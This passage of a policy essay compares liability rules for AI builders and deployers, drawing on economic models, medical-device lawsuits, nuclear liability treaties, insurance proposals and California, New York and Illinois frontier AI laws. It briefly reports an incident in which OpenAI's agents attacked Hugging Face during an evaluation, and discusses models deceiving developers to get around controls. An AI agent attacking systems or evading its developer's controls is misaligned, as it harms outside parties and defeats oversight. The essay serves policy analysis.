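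In the main version, only the downstream firms lose money when an accident happens, through fines or damage to their reputation. The builder still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer system saves those firms money and the builder can charge them more for it. When the builder invests more, the firms may invest less, but never so much less that the finished products become less safe.

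Competition usually leads the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Because part of its gain comes from their losses, the agencies would earn more in total if they all spent less. The public can benefit from the extra spending, but the agencies have this incentive only if accidents cost them money.

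The builder, on the other hand, may spend too little, because it receives only part of what its investment is worth to its customers. Suppose the builder charges a subscription and has as much bargaining power as each firm, so it keeps half the gain. Suppose also that 100 of the builder's general safety examples are worth 10 of a firm's own. Under Tsoy's formulas, the builder then collects only about a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry. As long as the firms still do some safety training themselves, they make up the difference, so the products are equally safe but cost more to make safe. If the builder does all the safety work, its underinvestment can make the products less safe.

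Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never makes the finished products less safe, whether it applies to the downstream firms or to the builder. A standard for the downstream firms changes nothing if they already meet it. If it is stricter, they invest more in safety, and the builder invests at least as much as before. Very strict standards cut everyone's profits, so downstream firms may refuse to use AI and the builder may leave the market. Such exits would be a drawback for travel agencies, but a supporter of a ban on machines capable of mass destruction would probably welcome them.

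Making the builder liable may not increase its investment in safety. If the legislature moves part of the existing liability from the downstream firms to the builder, the builder raises its fees to match, and investment and profits stay the same. New liability can raise or lower investment. It raises investment if more safety training would prevent most of the accidents that the builder has to pay for. If training can't prevent them, the new liability mainly makes the business less profitable, which leaves less money for safety.

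### Why the results differ

Tsoy attributes the backfire in Laufer and colleagues' work to simplified costs and the lack of a direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems to matter most. In the 1.8 floor example, the builder could safely stop work because the downstream firm had already promised it half the revenue. Suppose instead that the builder invests first and the two firms then negotiate a fixed fee that equally splits the profit left after the downstream firm's costs.

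If the builder added nothing, the downstream firm would add 2, because with a fixed fee it keeps all the revenue from any extra safety. The remaining profit would be 2, and the builder would receive 1. If the builder added 1, the remaining profit would be 4, and the builder would receive 2, or 1.5 after subtracting the 0.5 it spent. So the builder would add 1, and the floor of 1.8 would make no difference. Even a floor just below the new safety level of 3 wouldn't lead the builder to stop, because the downstream firm would then have to spend much more to comply and could afford only a small fee. The backfire disappears even with no competition and no change in costs.

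Making the builder liable improves safety in De Chiara and colleagues' work but may only raise fees in Tsoy's, because the two differ on whether customers can see how much the builder has invested in safety. In Tsoy's version, customers know this when they negotiate, so they already reward the builder for a safer system, and moving the liability gives it no new reason to invest. When customers can't see the investment, they can't reward it, so the builder invests only to avoid paying damages.

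| | De Chiara and colleagues | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the builder's system | One expert | One or more downstream firms that don't compete | Several competing firms |
| When the terms are set | As the builder invests, before the user knows the result | Before the builder invests | After the builder invests |
| Can users see the builder's safety work? | No | Yes | Yes |
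| Why safety pays | It reduces damages and protects the user's reputation | Customers pay more for it | It reduces the firms' accident costs, so they pay higher fees |
| Effect of burdening only the user | The builder invests nothing | A weak floor can lower safety | A floor never lowers safety |

Each set of assumptions fits some real arrangements. A company that sells access to an AI system usually trains it before agreeing on prices with most customers, as Tsoy assumes. A defence contractor that negotiates its payment before development begins is closer to the builder in Laufer and colleagues' example. A builder that gives away its weights charges no fee, so it can't earn more by saving its users money, and it largely lacks the incentive Tsoy describes.

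For machines that could kill hundreds, the most important question is how well customers can judge safety. They can compare AI systems on everyday tasks, but a dangerous failure may happen only once in a million uses. Even OpenAI took more than a week to pick up the activity that led it to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A hospital or an army would have little chance of spotting such behaviour before buying. De Chiara and colleagues' assumption about what customers can see is therefore the most realistic for rare, severe failures, which supports putting duties on builders. It is less clear that those duties should take the form of liability, because a large enough disaster would cause more damage than a builder could pay for.

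None of these papers was designed to study such a disaster. Tsoy expressly excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as a company collects more safety data, and that going without the extra data does little harm. Those assumptions are reasonable for bad travel advice but may be badly wrong for an AI agent that behaves well in every test and then attacks a power grid.

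### Evidence from medical devices

The theory leaves open whether more liability makes companies develop safer products or stop developing products. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied this question among American medical device makers. Like AI builders, these companies invest heavily in research and can injure people who had no way of judging the risk.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. It compared large groups of lawsuits with the companies' applications to the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator, to sell new products. A company facing such lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same type. Competitors that made that type of product also applied less often, though the drop was smaller.

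The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. The companies kept patenting at the same rate, and more of the new patents concerned safety. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer, with fewer reports of deaths and serious injuries after their release. So the companies seem to have both delayed and improved their products, which is roughly what supporters of liability hope for.

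Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of device problems in a database it did not disclose to the public. Galasso and Luo also found that whether reports were public substantially affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. A legislature that bans dangerous machines but keeps accident reports secret could therefore unintentionally weaken the threat of damages. In 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law protects devices that have passed the strictest form of approval from many claims under state law, and lawsuits over those devices fell.

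Two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo describe also suggest that liability can encourage innovation. In 1993, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore reported that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. This was only a correlation, and riskier industries might need more research anyway. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that companies patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' malpractice liability. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that builders invest nothing when only the operator pays. Doctors who feared lawsuits apparently wanted safer devices and could roughly tell which devices were safer.

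Liability harmed innovation much more when it extended to suppliers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes the case of Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed, and many of its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. At about the same time, the bankruptcy of a maker of silicone breast implants led to lawsuits against silicone suppliers. Suppliers of materials for all kinds of implants then began to withdraw from the market, because they earned little from implants and could lose a great deal.

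Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by 36% after 1990 compared with patents for other medical devices, even though their study left out jaw and breast implants. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall noticeably, since they had many other customers. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of materials from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the cost of injuries those devices might have caused.

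The lawsuits against DuPont resembled residual-manufacturer liability, because the victims turned to a rich supplier when the company that made the finished product couldn't pay. Hay and Spier's rule assumes that the supplier will stay in the market and charge more, but DuPont and others left. Galasso and Luo expect the same problem in AI and robotics, where many small companies depend on a few large suppliers and harm is hard to predict. The builder of a general-purpose AI system might refuse to serve medical start-ups if it had to pay for all their mistakes.

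The comparison with a plastics supplier is imperfect, because DuPont sold an ordinary material and had little control over the design of a jaw joint, whereas the builder of an AI system can usually make the system safer. A supplier's withdrawal is also not always a loss. If the threat of liability had persuaded a chip maker to stop supplying the firm that sold two hundred attack drones to a militia, few people would have objected. But the same threat might also stop the chip maker from supplying a hospital, so a specific ban on supplying parts for such swarms would achieve the same result more precisely.

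## Placing all liability on one party, as nuclear law does

The companies that equipped the first nuclear power stations had the same reason to withdraw as DuPont later had with jaw implants. A firm that sold valves for a reactor could be bankrupted by a meltdown, even though it earned little from the sale. To reassure these suppliers, governments in the United States and Europe made the plant's operator responsible for all the damage from an accident and protected the companies that designed and equipped the plant. Lawyers call this channelling.

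In nuclear law, the operator is the company that the national authority recognises as such, normally the licence holder. It decides to run the reactor and then runs it, so it is also the deployer. The reactor's designers and suppliers are the builders.

### One defendant for every claim

The Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries everywhere, made channelling an international rule. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) gives the reasons for the Paris rules. Suppose a badly designed pump fails at a nuclear plant and radiation harms people in a nearby town.

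1. The victims can claim only from the operator. They cannot sue the pump's manufacturer, although ordinary product liability law might have let them.
2. They must show that the accident caused their harm, but they need not show that anyone was careless.
3. The operator pays, up to any limit in national law, out of insurance or another guarantee that it had to arrange beforehand.
4. The operator and its insurer cannot recover the money from the pump's manufacturer unless a contract expressly lets them. They can also pursue an individual who caused the damage on purpose, but not that person's employer.

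The original Paris Convention capped how much a nuclear operator could owe. A revision signed in 2004 and in force since 2022 sets a minimum instead, so a country can choose a high limit or none. Germany has no limit. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, lists three layers of cover: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's country, and €300 million from the member states together.

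The Nuclear Energy Agency gives two main reasons for channelling all liability to the operator. First, if forty suppliers each had to insure against the same meltdown, insurers would have to hold money against forty policies, and the victims would be no better off. With a single policy, insurers can commit all their available funds to covering the operator. Second, victims avoid years of litigation in which the operator, the designer and the pump maker blame one another.

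The treaty makes this exception to ordinary law only for exceptional risks. It leaves out radioactive materials that hospitals and factories use, because they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and insurers already cover them.

### Indemnity in the United States

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, three years before the Paris Convention. Under the Act, victims of an American nuclear accident can still sue a supplier in principle. But the operator's insurance and indemnity agreements cover anyone who may be legally liable for the accident, so the money comes from the same fund whoever they sue.

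According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current sums.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | A pool of private insurers, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year per site | $500 million |
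| Payments after an accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The industry's liability for an accident at one reactor is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. The largest claims so far, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be about $48 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit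 might not provide.

Under American law, too, the party who pays for an accident need not be the only one with a duty to prevent it. The Department of Energy hires contractors to run its nuclear sites and covers their entire liability, so taxpayers would ultimately compensate the victims. But the department can fine a contractor for breaking safety rules, and the contractor's directors and employees can face criminal penalties for breaking them knowingly and wilfully. A legislature could similarly make one company pay all the compensation for an AI disaster and still make people at other companies criminally liable for breaking safety rules.

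### Whether protected suppliers become careless

A pump maker that victims can't sue has less reason to make a good pump. Tran reports that Germany and Austria contested channelling when countries drafted the Paris Convention. They argued that it placed a greater burden on the operator than a plant could bear, and that it put efficiency ahead of justice, since a negligent supplier might pay nothing.

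Suppliers still have some reasons to be careful. The operator is an expert buyer and can insist on a contract that lets it recover its losses from the supplier. The Paris Convention also leaves damage to the plant itself to ordinary law, so a supplier may have to pay for a ruined reactor even if it owes the neighbours nothing. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, and the companies settled. Regulators also examine a reactor's design before anyone may run it.

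In Hay and Spier's model, making only the user liable works well if the user can pay for all the harm and can see how safe the product is. A reactor operator roughly meets both conditions for small accidents, but neither for a Fukushima-scale disaster caused by a hidden defect. For accidents of that kind, the safety of a supplier's work depends mostly on the regulator, so the case for shielding suppliers from liability depends on how good the inspections are.

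### India's attempt to charge suppliers

India tried to channel liability to the operator while still giving suppliers a reason to be careful. Its parliament passed a nuclear liability act in 2010, when Indians were still angry about the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. Under the act, victims claimed from the operator, which could then recover the money from others. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* lists three grounds for recovery: a contract allowed it, someone had intended the damage, or the accident resulted from a supplier's act, such as providing defective equipment or poor services.

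India's 2010 nuclear liability act let plant operators seek compensation from suppliers of defective equipment, a ground for recourse that the Paris Convention lacks. This ground applied even if the contract did not mention it, as Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025* explains, so a foreign company could not be sure of negotiating an exemption. Another section of the 2010 act preserved claims under other laws, and suppliers feared that victims would use it to sue them directly.

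Foreign reactor makers considered the risk commercially unviable, according to *Back in Play*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 2015, India set up an insurance pool to reassure them, but it did not win them over, largely because they worried about the price of the insurance and the liability that remained.

Liability probably wasn't the only obstacle. Talks with a French company ran into disagreements over price, and the American reactor maker Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Russia's state nuclear company kept building reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, but a state-owned company may tolerate a risk that private shareholders would not. India's experience therefore supports the claim that some suppliers will refuse to sell without protection, but not that all of them will.

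India gave up the experiment in December 2025. Sharma (2026) reports in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* that the SHANTI Act, which received the president's assent on 20 December, replaced the 2010 act and ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power generation. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if somebody intended the damage, much as under the Paris Convention.

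The operator's liability limit for the largest plants doubled to 30 billion rupees (Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, 2025). Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* puts this at about $340 million, and the limit for the smallest reactors at only $11 million. The government covers the difference up to an overall limit of a little over $400 million, about a fortieth of the American figure. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* criticizes the new law for also ending ordinary damages claims against operators, which the 2010 act had allowed.

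Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, argues that the old right gave suppliers a critical incentive to build safely, which India has now lost. That is plausible in theory, but India's record can't confirm it, because no major accident tested the right and it could hardly make foreign suppliers more careful if they stayed away.

A right of recourse like India's might also drive suppliers away from dangerous weapons, and few people would regret that. But India's experience suggests that it would discourage private firms more than state-owned ones, and the most dangerous weapons are most likely to come from states.

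### Trout's proposal for AI developers

Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed a version of the nuclear system for AI. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would apply special rules to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or the things harmed, such as a power grid. The developer of the frontier model would be liable for them under four rules:

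- **Strict:** victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- **Exclusive:** they could claim only from the developer.
- **Limited:** the developer's liability would have a cap.
- **Insured:** the developer would have to carry insurance for it.

A cap on liability need not favour the developer because, as Trout points out, bankruptcy already caps what any company pays. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and no insurance. The victims of a $150 billion disaster could recover at most $50 billion. If the law set the cap at $200 billion and made the developer insure up to it, the victims could recover the full $150 billion. The developer would also pay a premium that reflected the whole $150 billion, which would address the judgment-proof problem before any harm occurred.

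Insurance would also help with overconfident companies, which van der Merwe and colleagues expect to push ahead fastest. A company's own optimism would matter less because an insurer would set its premium. Since there are no long records of AI disasters, Trout expects insurers to study how accidents could happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules. Insurers would probably have to pool their money, as American nuclear insurers do, which would make them less likely to leave this work to each other than if they competed.

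Trout's best evidence comes from the nuclear industry's own organisations. American utilities insure each other through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and to the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Utilities had reason to accept this supervision because each might have to pay for an accident at another's plant, and a bad accident anywhere would turn the public against them all.

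The argument for the cap is weaker. Trout thinks raising it far above about $200 billion would make developers less active but no more careful. If the activity is running a machine that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, the public may want less of it. Some campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, want no cap on developers' liability. But uncapped liability is hard to insure, and without insurance the developer's assets again limit what it can pay.

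It would also be hard to raise $200 billion. After almost seventy years, the American nuclear insurance pool offers $500 million per site, and most of the $16.3 billion comes from the owners of 95 reactors. If ten frontier developers shared $200 billion equally, each would owe $20 billion for a disaster that one of them caused. The largest could perhaps pay that, but a new company could not.

### Who resembles a reactor operator

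Nuclear law holds a plant's operator liable and protects its builder, whereas Trout would hold only the developer of an AI model liable. This reversal is defensible if the law made reactor operators liable because of what they control. The Nuclear Energy Agency says operators should be responsible because they are best placed to keep their plants safe. Trout thinks developers are in that position with AI, because deployers can do less to prevent harm when a model does more by itself and they know less about it.

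The comparison depends on how a model reaches its users.

| Feature of a reactor operator | Developer of a closed frontier model | Company deploying someone else's model |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the place where the machine runs | Yes, the model runs on computers it controls | Usually not, though it controls the tools and accounts the model can use |
| Needs a licence to run the machine | Generally not, though a legislature could require one | Generally not, though a bank or hospital needs one for its own business |
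| Has substantial assets | The largest do | Some do, and others are tiny start-ups |
| Belongs to a group small enough to inspect | Yes | No, there are far too many |

The developer of a closed model is the better match for the nuclear operator. But developers have no equivalent licence, and nuclear law relies on the licence to identify who pays. Under the Paris Convention, a court must accept the national authority's choice of operator. If a bank's AI agent combined one company's model with another's software, victims would first have to work out who counted as the developer, a dispute that channelling liability should prevent. A register of developers would solve most of this problem.

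A developer that publishes its weights looks more like a reactor's designer, because other people run the copies. Those people may be anonymous or too poor to pay damages, a problem that hasn't arisen under nuclear law because individuals don't run power reactors at home.

A law could treat the release of AI models much as the Paris rules treat the transport of nuclear material. An operator that sends material to another plant stays liable until the receiving operator accepts liability in a written contract or takes charge of the material. If thieves steal the material, the operator they took it from usually remains liable. A similar rule for AI would let a developer transfer a model and the liability for it, but only to a registered and insured host. Someone who published the weights for anyone to download would remain liable, because there would be no such host to take over the liability.

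That rule is narrower than the one *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws from nuclear law. The paper notes that a nuclear operator can be liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate, and infers that AI companies should remain responsible for downstream harm, even when others misuse their systems. The precedent fits a stolen model well, but it fits much less well when a competent customer has knowingly taken over the model, because nuclear liability would then move to the customer.

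The army most resembles a reactor operator, because it controls the drones, has money and is easy to identify. A strict copy of nuclear law would therefore make the army liable and shield the drone firm from claims. But many armies are immune from such claims, so shielding the firm would leave victims with nobody to sue. The Paris Convention also doesn't make operators liable for damage directly due to armed conflict, civil war or insurrection, so it offers no model for compensating the victims of the militia's attack.

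### Deployers who need not pay

If only the developer pays, deployers have less reason to be careful. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI agent control its grid after the developer has warned against it, and the agent causes a blackout in which people die. Under a strict copy of the Paris rules, the developer could recover money from the electricity company only if a term in their contract allowed it. Developers would soon put such a term in every contract.

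*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines exclusive liability more loosely, as a rule that governs only whom victims may sue. The developer can generally still recover money from others. If it could recover everything the deployer was able to pay, the result would be much like Hay and Spier's residual-manufacturer liability. Victims would still deal only with the developer, which would then have to pursue the deployer.

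This version is better for AI than the Paris one. Reactor suppliers needed protection because they might otherwise refuse to sell a component that earned them little, but a deployer that connects an agent to a power grid expects to profit from doing so and can decline to connect it.

### Doubts about insurance and borders

Trout now works for an insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the growth of this market. Even so, Trout and colleagues are cautious about how much insurers can do. They report that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so data on past losses go out of date quickly. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of uses, so one fault could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. By contrast, a meltdown at one nuclear plant doesn't damage reactors in other states.

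For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude risks they cannot yet insure, such as losses from a failure at a model provider. That is close to the disaster compulsory insurance is supposed to cover. They think insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but they expect the worst risks to need other sources of funding. Developers could insure each other, investors could buy bonds that lose their value after a catastrophe, and the rest of the industry could cover what a bankrupt developer owed. The government would pay for anything beyond that.

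Tran questions whether the public should pay at all. Governments backed vaccine makers during the pandemic because everyone needed vaccines quickly, but private companies develop AI mostly for profit, and it isn't as clearly a public good. State support could let the companies keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses. She also considers it close to infeasible to find the right party to charge in an industry where many small firms build on each other's work. Her view seems too pessimistic for closed frontier models, which have identifiable owners, but about right for models that thousands of people have altered.

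Accidents that cross national borders are another difficulty. The nuclear conventions send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened, which is easy to identify when a reactor leaks. It would be harder to identify for an AI agent, which might run on computers in Ireland, use a model trained in California and shut down hospitals in Kenya. Even the nuclear conventions left some victims out. The Paris and Vienna conventions operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically create liability to victims in a country that belonged to the other. China belongs to neither. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make an agreement on AI even harder to reach.

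A single country could require insurance without waiting for a treaty, at least for models offered to its own residents. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government could demand better security and contributions to the cost in return for covering the largest losses. It could also give insurers a summary of its classified tests of what a model can do. Compulsory insurance would work like a licence, because a developer could not lawfully offer its model if no insurer would cover it and the government refused to back it.

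## AI laws that bind the developer at the moment of deployment

Compulsory insurance would let insurers decide whether a developer could offer its model. A legislature can also directly forbid a developer to deploy a model that is too dangerous. Such a law forbids deployment, as Murphy and Woods's first law does, but it binds the builder. The legislatures of California and New York both passed such bills. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024. New York's governor signed the other, but the state removed the prohibition about three months later.

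### Two bills against risky deployment

California's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) prohibited a developer from using such a model, or offering it for commercial or public use, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a loosely supervised model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

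The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as lawmakers first passed it, used nearly the same test. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model when this would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act did set a numerical threshold for critical harm of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage.

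Both prohibitions covered only "unreasonable" risk, so a developer could go ahead despite some risk if it had taken enough care. SB 1047 listed what a court should consider in judging that care, including how the developer's safety plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A court did not have to follow the comparison, but it could have helped a careless developer whose competitors were also careless.

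Both bills covered a developer's own use of its model as well as its release to others. New York's bill exempted training and evaluation, while California's SB 1047 exempted only training and "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so New York's prohibition would probably not have applied. California's attorney general could have argued that a test was unreasonable if it ran without monitors that would have raised the alarm. SB 1047 also required the developer to have a written safety plan, protection against theft, and a way to shut down every copy it controlled before training began.

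New York's bill dealt expressly with the defence that somebody else chose to do the harm. If another person inflicted it, the harm counted against the developer only if all of the following were true:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

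This is closer to Feinberg's test of predictability than to Hart and Honoré's rule, because another person's free choice doesn't by itself clear the developer. But "probable" is a high standard. Suppose releasing a model carries a 2% chance that terrorists will use it to kill a thousand people. Most people would call that an unreasonable risk, yet the developer could argue that such an attack is not a probable consequence of the release. Read literally, the test would have weakened the prohibition for rare disasters, which are the main reason to have one.

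New York's attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $100 million would have faced the same maximums in both states, while one that had spent $1 billion would have faced ten times as much in California. California's penalties for developers mostly required actual harm or an imminent threat to the public, but in both states the attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation.

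SB 1047 addressed two ways a developer might avoid liability. It would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. It would also have required courts to disregard corporate structures that a group had set up to limit its liability unreasonably, which would have made it harder to avoid paying by placing dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets.

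### Newsom's veto and the replies to it

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones might give the public a false sense of security.

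Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). CBS News reports that start-ups and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. Another opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher whose start-up had raised $230 million. She argued that the bill would harm American innovation, and Newsom then chose her to help lead work on new safeguards, Fortune (2024) reports. In the same debate, Jeremy Howard argued for regulating deployment but not release.

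Newsom's point about small models is a good one, since the software in the invented drone swarm would probably fall far below SB 1047's threshold. But his point concerns which models a law should cover, not whom it should bind. A legislature could add a test of what a model can do and still bind the developer. New York's first version partly addressed the problem by also covering smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called knowledge distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

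His argument about context is stronger for some dangers than for others. An AI agent that runs a power grid is more dangerous than the same agent answering homework questions, and the electricity company that connects it to the grid should have duties of its own. But someone who wants to make a nerve agent can ask an ordinary chatbot at home, outside any high-risk environment. The danger then depends on what the model can tell him and whether it refuses, and the developer has far more influence over both than anyone who regulates hospitals or power stations.

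The developer of a closed model is the only party that can remove a dangerous ability from it for every customer at once, and this is enough to support the case for binding developers. Supporters often make the broader claim that only developers can test or change a model. That claim is too strong, because outside firms test models when developers let them, and anyone can alter a model with open weights.

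Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the risk that capabilities jump suddenly while regulators wait for such evidence, when society might be unprepared and it could be too late to reduce the danger. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to delay a harmless model, which deprives its users of some months of benefit, or to release a dangerous one, which nobody can withdraw once strangers have copied its weights.

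### What New York removed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She had proposed a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened somewhat before she signed, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the prohibition on deployment. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, therefore does not forbid a developer to deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass death.

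The amended law forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but does not address whether the model is safe. The Assembly's text of the amendment, published by the New York State Senate, sets the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day. The regulator must publish a list of the developers that have filed, which might help victims of a disaster identify whom to sue.

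Documents that developers write themselves could preserve some of the old prohibition. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, and reviews them before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. A company could be fined if it promised in its framework not to deploy a model capable of helping to build a nuclear weapon and then deployed one. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

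Under the amendment, "deploy" means only making a model available to third parties. A developer's own use no longer counts, although a large developer must send the regulator regular summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That rule helps regulators and customers, who depend on what developers tell them, but it does not stop a developer from deploying a model after honestly disclosing a serious danger.

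The rewrite also narrowed what developers must report. The first version covered escapes of model weights, failures of important controls and unrequested behaviour by a model, if they clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the Assembly's text, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A near miss can still qualify if, outside a test designed to provoke this, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might therefore go unreported. This is a serious weakness because near misses are the best warning a regulator is likely to get, and Gabriel Weil's plan to punish them works only if someone discloses them.

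### The laws compared

California replaced its vetoed bill with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and was the model for New York's rewrite. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Union's AI Act regulates developers before any harm occurs, and its new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people afterwards.

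| Law | Who must obey | Main duties | Threshold | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training; "large" means annual revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
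| New York RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | The same | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | The same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Much the same, plus registration and a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Audits apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
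| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of those models | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations; the European Commission can add other models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Product Liability Directive, from 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software developers, and sometimes importers or sellers | Compensate people harmed by a defective product | No minimum size of company or model | Full compensation, with no cap |

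The American fines are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that barely counts as large. The European Commission could impose a fine of up to $600 million on a company with annual revenue equivalent to $20 billion. The threat of bad publicity or a later lawsuit may matter more to American developers than the fines.

Illinois is the most demanding of the three states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first American law to require large AI developers to undergo outside audits. California's SB 1047 would have required them too, but neither SB 53 nor New York's law does. Auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law, which includes keeping the promises in its own framework. They may therefore approve a company whose promises are weak, but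 companies will find it harder to publish strong promises and quietly ignore them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law gives victims no new right to sue, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general.

All three state laws could also lose force. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. Cooley advises developers to comply with those laws until Congress or the courts act.

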